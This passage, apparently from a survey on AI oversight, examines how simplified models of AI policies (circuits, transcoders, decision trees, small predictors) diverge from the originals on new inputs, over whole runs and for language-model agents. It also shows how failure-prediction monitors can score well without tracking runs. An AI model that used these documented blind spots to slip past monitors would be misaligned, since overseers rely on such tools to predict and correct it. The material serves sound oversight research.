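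The network simplified by projection to four dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures it deviated considerably, although the original was still almost always right. Simplifying by clustering had the same problem. The original finds the most recent unmatched bracket by tracking nesting depth. The simplified vectors preserved coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that familiar strings rarely require. The stand-in had therefore not copied the original's mechanism, which kept working on the new structures.

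A simplification computed from data can miss features that matter only for new inputs, because those features may barely vary across the old ones. The robot's extra unit is an extreme case, since it outputs zero in every sampled state and projection therefore discards it, even though it is visible in the weights. Friedman and colleagues think that adding unfamiliar inputs to the data might narrow the gap in some cases, but features that the network represents only weakly could still be lost. An overseer would also need to know which unfamiliar inputs to add.

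One-hot attention matched the original well on new structures. On deeper strings it did slightly better than the original, so an overseer using it would have overestimated the network. At familiar depths, the original gives almost all its attention to one bracket. At greater depths it gives more attention to other brackets, and it can then make a mistake even when the right bracket still gets the most. One-hot attention therefore described the mechanism accurately only at familiar depths, which breaks the premise that the same mechanism operates in untested states. The weights are the same at every depth, but a simple description of what they do may hold only for some inputs.

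The second experiment used larger transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Projected versions of these models matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for tasks that need a precise rule, such as repeating an earlier name. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head that seems to do this copying, the simplified and original models agreed on repeated names 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because in real code the surrounding text also helps predict the next bracket.

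These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole mechanism at once could widen the gaps.

### One task, several mechanisms

Researchers often summarise a language model's behaviour on a task with a *circuit*, a small subset of the model's components and the connections between them. They usually find the circuit by averaging each connection's importance over many examples, which assumes the model handles all the examples in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests this assumption. Its faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than with the circuit switched off.

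One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

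Only those 7 pairs are strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because in the remaining pairs one circuit may contain the other. But a failure in one direction is still a problem for an overseer if the circuit came from the variant that happened to be tested.

A circuit can score well on a mixture of tasks even if the model uses a separate mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of box questions and sums. The circuit they found scored 0.70 on the box questions and 0.92 on the sums, whereas a circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit came from the circuits for the separate tasks, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one apparent explanation.

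Researchers can sometimes check whether a known mechanism still operates on a new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, do this with the kind of swap described above. In one task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers had already located a variable inside the model for whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues take this variable's value from a new sentence, insert it into several sentences that the model is known to complete correctly, and count how often the model then picks the name in the right position. If it rarely does, the model probably hasn't computed the variable properly, and its answer to the new sentence is probably wrong.

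When the names came from another language, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method on 8 of 10 kinds of shifted input. It helped less where researchers know only part of the mechanism. On ordinary exam questions, for example, the model's confidence predicted correct answers slightly better.

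This is the best evidence here that knowing a mechanism helps on unfamiliar inputs, and it comes from testing the second premise at each input instead of assuming it. But the test requires running the original, which already gives an overseer the action. Its main use in oversight would be to show whether a matching action came from the expected mechanism or matched by chance, which happens easily when there are only two actions.

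### Replacement models

Interpretability researchers also build stand-ins for large parts of a language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced one type of layer throughout an 18-layer model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using features that people can often interpret. The largest version predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure is lower than it would be for ordinary text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports 59% token accuracy in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

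To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the replacement match the original exactly, but this match is no evidence about any other prompt. When they changed internal values in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Large corrections are a useful warning that the replacement explains little. On a malware request written in scrambled capitals, corrections made up almost all of the analysis of the scrambled words, so the replacement explained almost nothing there. But an overseer has to run the original to compute the corrections.

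Rudin's point that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons also applies to replacements, as Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

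When a stand-in reaches an action by a different route than the agent does, the difference matters for prediction only if the two routes can lead to different actions. Suppose a low battery sets a "must charge" flag in the robot's memory, and the flag sends the robot to its charger. A stand-in that goes straight from low battery to charging predicts correctly unless someone changes the flag directly. If an operator sets it by hand while the battery is charged, the robot will go to its charger and the stand-in will predict that it won't.

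### Explanations that a solver can check

An explanation written as a program is exact, so a solver can search for inputs where it fails. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this for two circuits from earlier work, one for quotation marks and one for brackets. Somani fitted a small network to each circuit's answers, searched for a short program that gave the same answers, and used the solver to look for any input on which the program and the small network differ.

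Both programs matched all the examples in a finite dataset. For quotation marks, the solver still found an exception: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closes this with a double mark, which looks correct, but the circuit uses a single one. For brackets, the solver proved that no exception exists.

The bracket proof shows that the program matches the small network on a bounded set of simplified inputs. Somani compared that network with the circuit separately, so the proof doesn't cover the circuit's own computation or the full language model's. The exception for quotation marks refutes only the kinds of program that the search could build.

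Somani also looked for exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each circuit had to choose the right closing mark on prompts not used to find it.

| Prompts used to find the circuits | Quote circuit, fresh prompts right | Bracket circuit, fresh prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

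The last bracket circuit got every prompt right only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was hardly a simplification.

Somani then changed the model to make it easier to prove things about, replacing two attention heads with short programs and retraining only those heads' own weights. The final circuit for quotation marks has three connections and uses one of the two programs. It provably makes the right choice on all 1,280 listed prompts, even if every value at the last layer shifts by up to 0.01. Somani claims nothing about other prompts, and the solver found one outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof also does not show that the unmodified model's attention works like the program, so it helps an overseer only if the developer deploys the modified model.

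Before the change, deleting the two heads had left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model had another route to the same answer. A stand-in that copies only one route can pass every test and still fail in states where the other route determines the answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees for circuits over continuous ranges of inputs, using provers like those that check networks box by box. This removes the need to list prompts, but each guarantee still holds only within its range.

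### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a mechanism to prove how well it works over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copy what they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million possible sequences gives an average accuracy of 99.92%.

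A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average over positions. It checks only simple sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The network must be right on a given sequence if it is right on every simple sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and uses only numbers from the given sequence. This proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, with about four million times less computation.

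Even shorter proofs summarise part of the network by a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", and assume that everything the pattern leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. The best of these proves an accuracy of only 70%.

These results also certify a stand-in. If the stand-in is the rule "the network outputs the largest number", its fidelity is the network's accuracy. The 95.3% proof counts sequences on which the network must be right, so those sequences form a region of trust without errors. The proof covers even the untested sequences in this region, without assuming that the mechanism carries over to them.

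Small errors add up when a proof must assume the worst about each. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a better explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) added a formal proof for a type of layer that earlier explanations had left as a black box.

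People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one from a *crosscoder*, which uses a single list of learned features to describe the internal values at every layer of a network. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify differences by at most a factor of K, then

error after the next layer ≤ K · ε + new error in that layer.

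With K = 3 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the limit after ten layers is 295. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the limits were informative within single layers but too loose to prove anything about the whole model. This is partly because many features act on each unit, and the strongest contributes only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised the strongest feature's share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

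One alternative is to drop worst-case assumptions and estimate the average loss from the network's weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this by calculating how the network transforms a whole distribution of inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this is more efficient than running the network on random samples. However, the estimate has no guaranteed limit on its error, and a trained policy's weights are far from random.

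## Why agreement on single decisions may not carry over to whole runs

An overseer often wants to know how a whole run will go, such as whether the robot will get back to its charger. The charging robot and its stand-in provably agree when the battery level b is below 20 or at least 50, which covers 70% of all states. But any run that drains the battery enters the band between 20 and 50, and the two disagree somewhere in that band unless the distance d is exactly 50.

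Suppose the robot works at d = 80, starts with a full battery and loses one unit per step. Its threshold there is 44, so it keeps working for 57 steps and heads for the charger at b = 43. The stand-in predicts the first 57 actions correctly but gets the 58th wrong, because its rule has the robot leaving at b = 34, nine steps later. It predicts 98% of these 58 actions correctly but misses the robot's departure for the charger, which is the one event an overseer would ask about.

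Coverage therefore has to be measured over the states that runs visit. In this run, 51 of the 58 states lie in the region where the models provably agree, so coverage is 88% instead of 70%. But no run that starts with b above 50 and includes a trip to the charger stays inside the region throughout. A certificate for whole runs should state both figures.

### From one step to a whole run

Start the original and the stand-in in the same state, and let their surroundings respond to both in the same way. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, so their runs can part only at a disagreement. Let e₁ be the probability that they disagree at the first step of the original's run, e₂ at the second, and so on, and let e be the average over H steps. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

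P(any disagreement in H steps) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H = H · e.

If the original and the stand-in never disagree, their runs are identical, so a collision happens in both or in neither. The probability of any event therefore differs between them by at most H · e.

The error rate e must be measured on states that runs visit, not on an even grid of states, and those runs must have the same starting states and environment as in deployment. Either the original policy or the simplified model can choose the actions in these runs, because both produce the same run until they first disagree.

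H · e is also the average number of disagreements per run, so it can exceed 1. It overstates the share of affected runs when disagreements cluster. For example, at d = 20, the charging robot's stand-in is wrong nine times in a row, from b = 34 to b = 26. With e = 2% and H = 100, a run contains two disagreements on average. If disagreements were independent, 87% of runs would contain at least one, compared with only 22% if they always came in a single block of nine.

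To guarantee that at most 1% of 200-step runs contain a disagreement, the overseer needs e to be at most 0.00005. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 fresh states without a disagreement, each from a different run. Testing whole runs is much better. If 299 fresh runs contain no disagreement, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs do. This also takes about 60,000 queries to the original, but only 299 runs instead of about 60,000.

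Published simplified models are far from such low error rates. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) summarised a policy that reconfigures a power grid as a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the policy's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. If its errors were independent, it would match the policy on 20 decisions in a row less than 1% of the time. Agreement within the top three actions was 99.9%, which is useful for a single decision, but three candidates per step allow about 3.5 billion different sequences over 20 steps.

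### When the stand-in chooses the actions

The problem can be worse in imitation learning, where one policy is trained to copy another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the copy's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. If the copy errs with probability e on the states the original visits, the probability that it makes any mistake in a run of H steps is at most He. But its first mistake can take it to states unlike any in its training data, where it may be wrong at every remaining step, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as H²e. With H = 200 and e = 0.00005, that is an average of 2 mistakes per run, even though at least 99% of runs contain none.

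*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the model is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, then by the paper's formula it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to use its own previous predictions.

This growth arises when the stand-in replaces the agent, or when the overseer runs the stand-in forward in a simulator to make a forecast. After the first disagreement, the forecast may follow a different run from the agent's. The growth doesn't affect an overseer who predicts one step at a time while the agent acts. The stand-in's errors then don't change where the agent goes, so the expected number of wrong predictions is exactly H · e.

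DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, gathers the original's answers in the states that the stand-in reaches. In the early rounds, the original can still choose some of the actions, because a poor stand-in would otherwise wander into states that stop mattering once it improves. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon, at least one of the resulting stand-ins has an error rate on its own states close to the best that any single model of its type could achieve on all the states collected. Its extra cost is then roughly

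u · H · e,

where e is now the error rate on the stand-in's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. If the original can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as H, and the quadratic growth returns.

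DAgger suits forecasts in a simulator, but it can be a poor choice for one-step predictions. This is because a tree of limited size has to use some of its branches on states that it would reach but the agent would not.

All of this assumes a fixed set of actions. Two steering angles almost never match exactly, so the runs separate at the first step, and what matters is how fast the gap grows. A deviation of 0.01 degrees that grows by 5% per step exceeds 170 degrees after 200 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for copies from a class of simple, smooth policies, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even if the original policy and the system it controls both damp out disturbances. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth. With discrete actions, the growth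 is at most polynomial.

A copy can also succeed at the task and still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree fitted to a network that controls a system by applying a force. The tree followed the network closely on recorded states and succeeded in all 50 runs of 1,000 steps. But the tree can output only a few levels of force, so when it controlled the system itself, it switched rapidly between them, while the network applied force smoothly. An overseer could have used the tree to predict success but not wear on the motor.

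### The drones' trees and networks

Farooq and Iqbal had to account for the horizon when they applied their results about decision trees to the networks that control the drones. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states, and a run lasts up to 200 steps, so H · e is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. As they acknowledge, adding this to the 0.3% collision probability they had verified for the trees gives an upper limit above 1, which is useless for a probability. The 4.2 disagreements are also for only one drone. A team of five has about 21 per run, and any of them could affect whether two drones collide.

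They therefore compared the model checker's figures with their 10,000 simulated runs of the networks.

| Event | Verified for the trees | Simulated with the networks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones always keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
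| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The differences are tiny compared with the bound, but each is larger than the simulation's margin of error, so they are probably real. The networks did better on all six measures. One reason is that the verified model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, to represent the tree's uncertainty. Without these random actions, the collision figure falls to 0.25% and the separation figure rises to 97.6%, both closer to the networks' figures.

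Farooq and Iqbal attribute the pattern to where the disagreements occurred. Most were in crowded areas, where the drones' messages matter most, but only 7% were within two cells of another drone. This plausibly explains why the safety figures carried over better than the teamwork figures. Still, 7% of 4.2 disagreements per drone per run is about 0.3 within that distance. Since collisions were so rare, nearly all of these must have been harmless.

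The simulation is strong evidence about collisions even without the trees. The collision rate was 0.2%, or about 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, so for the same starting positions, the networks' true collision probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The trees are still useful for finding which situations lead to collisions.

Farooq and Iqbal also propose a more cautious model. It would replace each estimated action probability with a confidence interval, and the model checker would use the worst values in those intervals. They expect this to raise the verified collision limit from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which would still meet the 1% requirement.

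### Weighing disagreements by what they cost

The bound H · e treats every disagreement as if it decided the run. A more precise calculation asks how much each one changes. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of a collision if the agent takes action a in state s and the original then controls the rest of the run. If we hand control from the original to the stand-in one step at a time and add up the changes, we get

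P(collision with stand-in) − P(collision with original) = H × average of [Q(s, stand-in's action) − Q(s, original's action)].

The average is over the states that the stand-in visits. States where the two agree contribute nothing to it. If no disagreement changes the collision probability by more than u, the total difference is at most u · H · e, the same product as in DAgger's guarantee.

For one drone with 4.2 disagreements per run, a limit of one percentage point requires u ≤ 0.24 percentage points. A value that small is plausible when the other drones are far away, but a wrong move beside another drone can cause a collision immediately. An overseer worried about collisions therefore needs a region of trust that includes the states close to other drones, even if those states are rare.

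Bastani and colleagues use the same idea, with reward in place of collisions, to train the trees in VIPER. They weight each state by how much future reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action there, so training concentrates on the states where the choice matters. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAgger, which doesn't use these weights, needed 7,967.

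The VIPER paper gives an example in which plain agreement picks the worse copy. The original walks left along a corridor, then takes a different action at the end to collect a large prize. A copy that always goes left agrees with it almost everywhere but misses the prize. A copy that always goes right disagrees throughout but collects a prize at the other end that is worth almost as much. VIPER's measure prefers the second copy, which is the better replacement for the original. But an overseer who used that copy to predict where the agent will go would be wrong at every step.

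For oversight, the weights should therefore come from the harm the overseer wants to predict, not from the agent's reward. If the reward leaves out some kind of damage, VIPER's weights won't reflect it, and the simplified model may be wrong about the actions that cause it. The overseer would have to estimate Q for that damage, usually by simulating many runs from each state in a sample.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes a related method that fits a linear policy to a fixed set of the original's runs, without querying the original again. The linear policy should give each action about the same probability as the original does, while favoring actions with a high *advantage*, which is how much more reward an action brings than the original's average choice in that state. The motivating example is a trading agent. Whether the agent buys usually makes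 little difference, but at a few moments the price moves sharply, and a copy has to choose correctly at those moments.

On a pole-balancing task, where small errors quickly compound, the weighting raised the average score and made it vary less between trials. Several of the task's 100 actions had the same effect by design, so many disagreements were harmless. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, small errors matter little, and plain imitation was good enough. But since all the data come from the original policy's runs, the method can't correct the linear policy in states that only the linear policy reaches.

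A tree can also fail where the original network doesn't. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. A solver then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in this case. After Bastani and colleagues made a small repair to the tree, the solver proved that it never loses, but they had no way of knowing whether the network has failures of its own.

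### Forecasting from the current state

An overseer with a simulator can build a simplified model that covers only the next few steps. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) start many simulated copies of the agent in its current state and let the original policy choose their actions. After each step, they group the copies by the action the policy chooses next. This produces a tree of possible futures, where each branch shows a sequence of actions and its estimated probability. The tree has no branches for states the agent can't reach from its current one.

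The trees were tested by letting the original agent choose only from the actions in the tree. In a simple grid world where every move succeeds, the agent lost no reward. When 10% of moves went astray, it lost 4.4% of its reward with trees of up to ten steps and 1.3% with trees of up to three steps. In a simulated epidemic, an agent that chose the order in which cities start vaccination lost 1.6% of its reward with the trees and 23% with LIME, a method that fits a linear model around one state. These figures don't measure how often the agent followed the sequences marked as likely in the tree.

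The trees also leave out rare events. For the epidemic, Mern and colleagues simulated 2,000 copies and stopped extending any branch with fewer than 250, so the tree doesn't follow futures with a probability below about one in eight. When there are too many different actions, the method moves copies with uncommon actions to a branch with a similar action. This keeps the tree readable, but an overseer may care most about the rare events. The simulated runs are better evidence about those. If a disaster never occurs in 2,000 runs, its probability is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, provided the simulator is accurate.

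### Collisions in the compressed aircraft system

Random simulation can miss rare failures, so Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They studied the networks that compress the collision-avoidance table for unmanned aircraft. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

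The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks, and then takes four steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets, 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keep the ones where they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
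4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

If every search runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. If a search reaches a starting point, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replayed encounter is safe, they round more finely and try again.

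They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a much faster one came within range, but it couldn't get away in time. In another, the aircraft had already cleared the path of a fast aircraft coming up behind it and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the system ordered a turn that put it back in the other's path about a minute later.

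A third collision ended a 159-second encounter. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the other aircraft passed directly behind, and its recorded direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction, but the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the collision.

Safety could be proved only under narrower conditions. The system with rounding is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original system allowed a collision.

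Random simulation found far fewer extreme cases than the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and repeated this a hundred times. Each set produced 17 collisions on average. The system's own aircraft was never faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 882. These results are consistent with the earlier simulations in which the networks did better than the table, because a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause a few.

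Many earlier checks of these networks concerned single decisions. One check was whether the system orders a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network can pass this check and still cause a collision, because the check doesn't cover how the aircraft moves or what the system orders next.

The collisions are weaker evidence about agreement between a stand-in and its original. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table, so the table might have given the same fatal advisories, and a network that matched it perfectly would then have had the same collisions. The networks also belonged to an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to the later design, which falls back on the table wherever the box-by-box check fails.

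Exact agreement carries over to runs of any length, because if the models agree in every state that a run can visit, e is zero and so is H · e. The box-by-box check doesn't quite establish exact agreement. In boxes with more than one advisory, the network and the table may still choose different turns, and the two flights can then separate.

### Settling a run one decision at a time

For some properties, checking single decisions is enough. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an *envelope*, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. A separate proof shows that a system that takes only allowed actions stays safe indefinitely. The method then only has to check that each decision the network makes is allowed. For collision-avoidance networks, it either proves this or lists all the regions where the network chooses a disallowed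 action.

An overseer can combine an envelope with a region of trust. Suppose the charging robot uses at most one unit of battery per step while working, and the trip home uses 0.15 units per unit of distance, or at most 15 units in total. The stand-in predicts charging whenever b is below 20, and the overseer has already proved this prediction correct. The robot therefore turns for home with at least 19 units left. The battery stays below 20 on the way, so the robot keeps going until it arrives, with at least 4 units left.

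So the robot never runs out of power, however long the run and whatever it does at battery levels between 20 and 50. The proof holds even though almost every run contains a disagreement, because the region of trust includes all the states that determine whether the robot gets home. The proof doesn't show when the robot will leave, because the robot nearly always leaves at a battery level between 20 and 50.

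## Agents built on language models

The charging robot's state is two numbers, but the state of an agent built on a language model is text. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes in the agent's memory, the results its tools have returned and the list of tools it may use. The policy includes the model version and the sampling setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its next words.

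A program called the *harness* puts this text together at each step. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The paper's standard harness shows the model only the last four steps of a run, so the state doesn't include anything older. A harness that summarised the whole run would give the same model different text, and the agent might act differently.

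Nobody can list these states or divide them into boxes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ forms, and long prompts rarely recur word for word. A region of trust therefore has to be defined by *features*, which are facts a program can compute from the text.

### Two identical refund requests

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop and can either approve a request or pass it to a human. A simplified model of the agent's policy uses two features, predicting approval if the refund amount is below $50 and the purchase is less than 30 days old.

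Two customers each request a $40 refund after 12 days, so the simplified model predicts approval for both. But the agent's memory contains a note that one of them has already had three refunds this month, and the agent passes that request to a human.

Suppose 20% of the requests in this region come with such a note. The agent approves 10% of those and 95% of the others, which makes 78% overall. If the amount and the date tell us nothing more within the region, any stand-in that uses only them will be wrong at least 22% of the time. With a third feature for the note, the error rate can fall to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. In general,

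lowest possible error rate = average of (1 − share of the most common action),

where the average runs over all combinations of feature values, weighted by how often each occurs.

Some of the remaining 6% may come from missing features and some from sampling, because the agent can choose different actions in the same state. The overseer can distinguish the two by running the agent many times from one complete state. If the agent approves in 19 of 20 runs, no additional feature will predict the exception. The certificate should then state its tolerance as a distance between predicted and actual probabilities, since even a perfect stand-in would mispredict some individual actions.

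### The same facts in different words

The wording of a state description can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself, then chose to move forward, stay or move back. The agents had no memory and were not told to line up.

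Ezaki and colleagues described the same positions with a summary of six numbers, a histogram with 24 bins labelled by their centres, and the same histogram with the bins labelled by their edges.

Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini lined up in all 12 runs with the summary in which their choices pulled them together, but in none of 24 runs with the histograms. For agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite happened when each move was large. They lined up in all 12 runs with the histograms and in none of six with the summary.

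Different descriptions also lead the agents to different positions, so Ezaki and colleagues used 48 fixed situations and showed each one to GPT in all three forms, 32 times per form. On a scale from 0 (identical action probabilities) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance between descriptions was 0.34, compared with 0.09 between repeated measurements of the same description. The two histograms were 0.29 apart.

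Even small changes in presentation affected the probabilities. When Ezaki and colleagues put the six summary numbers in a table, the probabilities changed by 0.145 on average, although in 27 of the 48 situations they did not change at all. Adding irrelevant text changed them by 0.41.

These were small models doing an artificial task, so the numbers may not apply to a refund agent. A certificate should still specify the exact format in which the agent receives information, or be based on tests that cover every format in use.

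### Small predictors in place of the agents

A run of 17 agents over 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model. Ezaki and colleagues tried to replace GPT in these runs with small predictors, one for each description. Each predictor received 15 numbers about the other agents' positions, such as how evenly they split into two opposite groups. The predictors for the two histogram descriptions also received the 24 bin values. Each predictor output a probability for each of the three actions.

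Ezaki and colleagues first tested the three predictors on controlled inputs (artificial arrangements of the other agents) held out from training, and all three passed. Replacing GPT in new runs was a harder test, because a predictor's mistakes change the positions it later receives as input. Before trying this, the team checked whether the training data covered the arrangements that arise when GPT's agents interact.

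Both histogram predictors failed the coverage check, so Ezaki and colleagues never used them in new runs. For the histogram labelled by edges, they examined 1,430 arrangements. Each had an exact match in the training data, so any distance check would have passed them all, but only 5.3% had adequate support. For 64.4%, GPT had responded too inconsistently to the most similar training inputs. For the other 30.3%, GPT had mostly moved when given those inputs but tended to stay put when given the arrangement itself.

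This is the refund problem in real data, where inputs with matching features led to different actions. Ezaki and colleagues couldn't tell whether the predictor lacked a feature, whether they had made too few calls per input, or whether the provider had changed the model between measurements.

The predictor for the six-number summary had better coverage, but it blurred a sharp change in GPT's behavior. GPT mostly stays put when the other agents form two equal groups on opposite sides, but it starts moving again as soon as the split is 52 to 48. A Gaussian process blurs the charging robot's sudden switch in much the same way. In 30 arrangements from real runs where GPT never stayed, the predictor gave staying an average probability of 13%.

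Ezaki and colleagues repaired the predictor by splitting it in two. One part handles nearly balanced arrangements, and the other handles everything else using only the six most similar training examples. The average probability of staying in those 30 arrangements fell to 3%. They then froze the repaired predictor and compared both versions with GPT in 44 new runs, which took 55,600 calls.

| Quantity predicted (each from 0 to 1) | Reduction in average error | 95% interval |
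|---|---|---|
| How often the agents move | 0.057 | 0.035 to 0.080 |
| Probability of staying | 0.061 | 0.037 to 0.084 |
| How closely the agents line up at the end | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.023 |

The repair clearly helped on average, though some results got worse. Testing the repair required new runs because the old ones had guided it. But the repaired predictor could be better than the faulty one and still not be accurate enough for a certificate.

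### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can also get a high score by recognising which tasks are hard, without learning anything about what the agent is doing. This matters for tools that monitor an agent and predict whether it will fail. Researchers usually score these tools on a mix of runs from many tasks, using AUROC, which compares pairs of failed and successful runs.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. If every run of the easier task gets a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the harder task gets 0.9, the scores depend only on the task. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs. The scores rank 81 pairs correctly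 and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties within a task, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the scores can't separate a successful run from a failed one on either task.

The same thing happens at a large scale. The table gives results for about 80,000 runs of a coding agent built on three Llama 3 models. The last column compares only runs of the same model on the same task.

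| Information used | AUROC, all tasks mixed | AUROC, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The prediction from 20 turns covers only runs that lasted that long. On another 67,000 runs by an agent built on a larger Qwen model, the same-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, which is no better than chance.

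In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found similar results with seven newer models on 500 software issues. They measured each issue's difficulty by how many of 16 other models failed it. That measure alone had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the first 20 steps of a run. Adding these predictors to difficulty and the model's identity made no measurable difference.

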